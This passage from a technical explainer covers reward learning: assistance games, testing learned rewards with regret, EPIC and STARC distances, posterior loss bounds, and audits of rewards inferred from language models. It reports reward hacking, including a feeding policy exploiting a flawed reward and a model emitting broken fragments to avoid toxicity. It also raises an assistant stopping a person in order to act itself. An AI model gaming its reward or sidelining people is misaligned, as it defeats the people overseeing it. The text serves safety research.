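| Person | Literal robot | Robot that assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
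| Ignores the robot's inference | 75% | 62.5% |
| Teaches | 75% | 100% |

The robot that assumes teaching does worse with someone who wants B and happens to place the side block first, but that person can learn to start with the top block next time. Someone who wants A cannot succeed with the literal robot, however much they learn. In this example, the literal robot is more accurate on average with people as they are, but the robot that assumes teaching is easier to correct.

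*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the learner hand decisions to an advisor. Under certain assumptions about the advisor, the learner avoids irreversible mistakes while it learns and eventually obtains most of the available value. But this guarantee also depends on a prior that includes the true environment. A designer who needs a stop command to work however confident the learner is should therefore make obeying it a hard constraint, because otherwise the learner's obedience depends on its beliefs.

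### Assistance at scale

Most experiments with assistance games have used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in Minecraft, a block-building game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. They earn 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

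Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

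Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. A search procedure uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of moves before the assistant chooses a move. In the same test, this assistant built 27% of the house.

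The designers also needed a realistic model of the person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator built too slowly, because small errors accumulated, while models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people do. Combining imitation with search came closest to human speed while still predicting human actions well. With that model in the person's place, Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways of training an assistant:

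| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a test with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by copying and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others of the same kind, so it was using corrections as evidence about the goal.

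These results show that an assistant can act usefully when it is very uncertain. They are weaker evidence of how it would defer to a person whose goal it has badly misjudged, because the test houses, though new, came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, which they found hard to apply to single moves in the game.

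In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study T rounds of interaction between a human who sees the state of the world and an assistant who sees only the human's actions. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows. They prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. These results cover the worst case, and particular games, such as the block task, can be much easier.

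Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would know the real goal, the assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to mislead the user. But the assistant would learn to serve the simulated user, so it would misread real people wherever that model was wrong about how they ask, correct or give up.

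## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Demonstrations are a poor test of a reward learned from them. Every reward in the feasible set makes the teacher's behaviour optimal, so they all pass. Holding back some of the trips as test data doesn't help, because they come from the same driver on the same roads as the training trips.

The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and see what it does, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the rollout method. The policy may behave badly even though the reward is good, because the training algorithm failed to optimise it. The check also misses mistakes in the reward about choices the policy never faces, such as the choice between motorway lanes while the back road is open.

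### A test procedure

The test environments should therefore require choices between options that the demonstrations did not compare. A designer can remove the teacher's favourite option, change what an action leads to, or raise the rewards at stake. The three tests of CoCoRL (same task, new task, new dynamics) are a reasonable template. The active method of Villin and colleagues also suggests which dynamics to test, since it collects demonstrations under those where the current reward may fail worst.

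In each environment, the designer trains a new policy on the learned reward and measures its regret against the best policy available to that learner, using the target's own dynamics and discount factor, as Hao and colleagues did. The designer also needs to count safety violations separately, because a high return can hide them. That count has to use the true limit or a person's judgement, because a policy trained to respect a learned cost will usually look safe by that same cost.

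The last step is to repeat the earlier steps with several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. The table gives the regret of three such rewards for a driver who always takes the back road. The third is the true reward after potential shaping, stored by state and action.

| Test environment | True reward | Rewards of the two lanes swapped | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
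| Back road closed | 0 | 0.684 | 0 |
| Turn for the back road leads straight to the destination | 0 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

A designer who tested only the closed road would have approved the shaped reward.

Computing regret requires the true reward, which the designer knows only in simulation, with an artificial teacher. With a real driver, the designer can still take the policy that is best for one candidate reward and compute its loss under the others. If every loss is small, the policy does well whichever candidate is right. If the candidates disagree, as they do here about the motorway lanes, the designer should ask the driver, because a majority vote among the candidates is not evidence of which is right. Some candidates should come from a different model of the teacher, because rewards learned with the same wrong model can agree and still be wrong.

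### Accurate on the data, wrong after optimisation

A learned reward can also predict its test data almost perfectly but fail as soon as a learner optimises it. Suppose the data contain 1,000 trips with their true returns: 990 on the back road, nine in the slow lane and one in the fast lane. The learned reward gives the correct return for the back road and the slow lane, but 2 instead of 0 for the fast lane. Its average error is 2/1,000, or 0.002 per trip. A car that optimises this reward takes the fast lane every time and loses the whole 0.855.

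For a single choice like this one, a short argument shows how small the average error would have to be. An option that truly falls short of the best by Δ can win only if the errors on those two options add up to at least Δ. Each error counts in the average in proportion to how often its option appears in the data. If the rarest option has frequency p, then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\text{average error}}{p}$$

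With p = 0.001 and an average error of 0.002, the bound is 2, which is more than anyone could lose here. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of 0.0001 or less. If an option never appears in the data, no average error is small enough to guarantee this.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks. They learned each reward from 52,326 comparisons between trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

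| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed difference in position instead of the distance, and a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one at the mouth. In some of the experiments, rewards that were more accurate on validation data went with worse behaviour.

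Tien and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from the learned reward or from training by scoring both policies with that reward. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the training algorithm had optimized the reward well and the reward itself was wrong. If the successful policy had scored higher, the algorithm would have missed a policy that was better under the learned reward.

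Recent theory on language models also considers more than a learned reward's average error. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on the regret of this method that grows with the reward model's largest error. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, because optimisation changes which answers the language model gives.

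One safeguard is to penalise the learner for moving its occupancy measure away from that of a trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, under its definition of reward hacking, a suitable penalty of this kind improves the true reward, and it reports better results in every environment tested. The motorway car has to depart from the driver's behaviour, so it would need a separate safe policy to stay close to.

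### Distances between rewards

Training a policy for every candidate reward and environment takes a lot of compute. Reward distances compare two reward functions directly, but one of them has to be the true reward or a good substitute for it.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

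where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, without regard to the dynamics. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Since the dynamics play no part, one EPIC distance gives a bound for many environments at once. For optimal policies, the regret is at most

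$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either policy makes some transition more often than the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage of 100 states and five actions, K can be as large as 50,000, and at γ = 0.9 the distance is then multiplied by eight million times the size of the reward. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it rarely gives a useful figure. Exact computation also requires the reward of every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers feasible only in small environments. Larger ones need sampling.

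The choice of coverage can determine the result. Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. They also designed a reward called Mirage to fool the method. It equals the true reward except at a spot far from the usual route, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, expert's trips | Distance, mix of expert and random trips | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
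|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's trips but produces the worst policies in the table. Coverage has to include places the learner might go, which demonstrations alone don't provide. The third row shows why testing a reward should include training a new policy on it. The policy that adversarial IRL trained alongside its reward earned −5.4 in the first maze, close to the best possible, but a new policy trained on the same reward earned −27.3.

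*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that take the dynamics into account. The family includes the distance between standardised rewards that Skalse and Abate used to study wrong models of the teacher. Another version adjusts each reward by subtracting the value of the current state under a fixed policy, adding the discounted value of the next state, and averaging over next states. If that policy picks a road at random, the junction is worth 0.513, and the three roads become 0.342, 0.171 and −0.513. Swapping the lanes gives 0.342, −0.513 and 0.171. Both lists are then scaled to length 1, and the distance between them is halved so that opposite rewards are 1 apart. The two rewards are 0.76 apart, which is far, although both send the driver down the back road.

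For any STARC distance d there is a constant U such that, if policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learned reward, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d$$

where J is the true return. This covers any two policies, so it applies to a learner that may use only some of them. The bound scales with the range of returns over all policies, however, and that can be large compared with what a restricted learner has to choose between. STARC distances also give a lower bound: if the distance is large, some pair of policies exists for which following the learned reward loses a lot.

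Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC because its bound depends on the size of the reward entries, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same reward. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The method still ranked the four test rewards correctly.

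A STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to compute it. The shaped reward in the procedure above has a distance of 0 from the true reward at the original junction and 0.75 once the turn leads straight to the destination. The designer should therefore compute the distance with the target's dynamics. Both kinds of distance also ignore positive rescaling, so neither can show that a doubled reward will outweigh a penalty the learner subtracts.

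When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups. That works only if the methods make different mistakes.

### Bounds on loss from a posterior

A Bayesian learner can estimate its possible loss without knowing the true reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw many rewards from the posterior and compute how much a given policy would lose under each. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of the loss that the policy has a 5% chance of exceeding. They use the 961st instead to allow for sampling error, which gives 95% confidence in the bound if the samples are independent.

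In 200 random grid worlds, this bound averaged 0.94 after a single demonstration and held 98% of the time. An earlier bound based on feature totals would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach the same figure. The method can also rank policies from any source. After one demonstration of safe driving that changed lanes at random, it ranked three policies correctly:

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound from features |
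|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right-hand lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound puts all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, so it gave the safe policy the largest penalty because of its choice of lane.

The posterior bound is only as reliable as the assumed model of the teacher. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the learner assumed near-perfect choices, the bound was often below the true loss. Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. The learner that mistook a driver's missed turnings for a preference would compute a 95% bound of zero on the loss from always taking the fast lane, when the true loss is 0.855.

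When a learner has its own limits, the comparison should be with the best policy those limits allow. Brown and Niekum's method supports this, because their loss can be replaced with any loss that depends on a reward and a policy.

### Short tests of a learner's values

Checking whether a learner's reward is good enough can take far fewer questions than identifying it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) looks for the shortest "driver's test" that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. It defines a robot as aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the human's. A reward of zero everywhere fails this definition because it makes every policy optimal, including ones that are bad for the human.

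When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the test is a list of strict inequalities, one for each way an optimal action beats a worse one. In the route problem, with weights w₁ for the back road and w₂ for the slow lane, the list is w₁ > w₂ and w₁ > 0. The weights (0.5, −0.4) pass, although they send the motorway car into the fast lane. Closing the back road adds the inequality w₂ > 0, which these weights fail. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from all the environments that matter, so the learner's own environment must be included.

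The tests can be very short. In a grid world with an island and water, two questions about pairs of routes were enough to verify any rational robot. In a driving simulator, a test built from 100 preferences of a simulated human needed only six questions and classified every test reward correctly. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states and reward, however much the dynamics differ. The tester must know the true reward and see the robot's complete optimal policy in both. All the exact results assume the robot acts rationally on some reward. Watching single actions can never give certainty, because a robot that acts partly at random may choose differently next time.

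### Audits of rewards inferred from language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these checks to rewards inferred from language models. The teacher is a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the demonstrations are its answers alongside those of a baseline model. In validation experiments, the researchers know the reward used in training, so they can compare the inferred reward with it.

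Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, audited small models that had been trained with a toxicity classifier to avoid toxic text. They fitted a Bayesian reward in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the baseline's 77% of the time. On a separate helpfulness task, the figure was 73%.

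In the last stage, they trained a one-billion-parameter version of the baseline model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments that ignored the prompt, an example of reward hacking. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. Predictive accuracy alone might not have revealed this difference. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 76.0% after fitting in one round and 75.2% after fitting in five, but the posterior was much narrower after five rounds.

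That narrowing shows that the learner has become more certain, which also happens when its model of the teacher is wrong, but Bou and colleagues treat it as evidence that ambiguity has fallen. Their approximation also treats the feature weights as independent, so it can't represent cases where two weights trade off against each other. The uncertainty was still useful. When the auditors planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected answers with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

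*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick the trained model's answer from a set whose other answers all come from the baseline. The network's scores correlated with the known rewards at 0.89 or higher, and models retrained on these scores won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the originals. The method then splits the score into features and flags those that are unusually high on known examples of reward hacking, with more than 90% precision. Because it needs such examples, it could miss a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

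Beigi and colleagues aim only for a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, so the inferred reward omits anything the baseline already did. Both audits go further than reproducing demonstrations, because they optimise the reward and examine the result. But the retrained model starts from the same baseline and does the same kind of task, so neither result shows that the reward would suit a model with different limits or a different task.

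### Telling the failures apart

Similar failures can need different fixes. A car that stays in the fast lane may have the wrong reward, or it may have a constraint that wrongly forbids the slow lane. A better reward would fix only the first problem.

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward chosen | Regret appears when the teacher's favourite option is gone, and changes between rewards that fit equally well | Ask the teacher to compare the disputed options |
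| Penalty outweighed | No violations at first, then violations as the task's rewards rise | Use a separate constraint |
| Limit too strict | No violations, but a low return or no permitted policy | Add safe demonstrations of other tasks |
| Wrong model of the teacher | Candidates agree until the assumed noise or discount factor changes, or the teacher's corrections contradict them | Add rankings, corrections or a teacher with a known shortfall |
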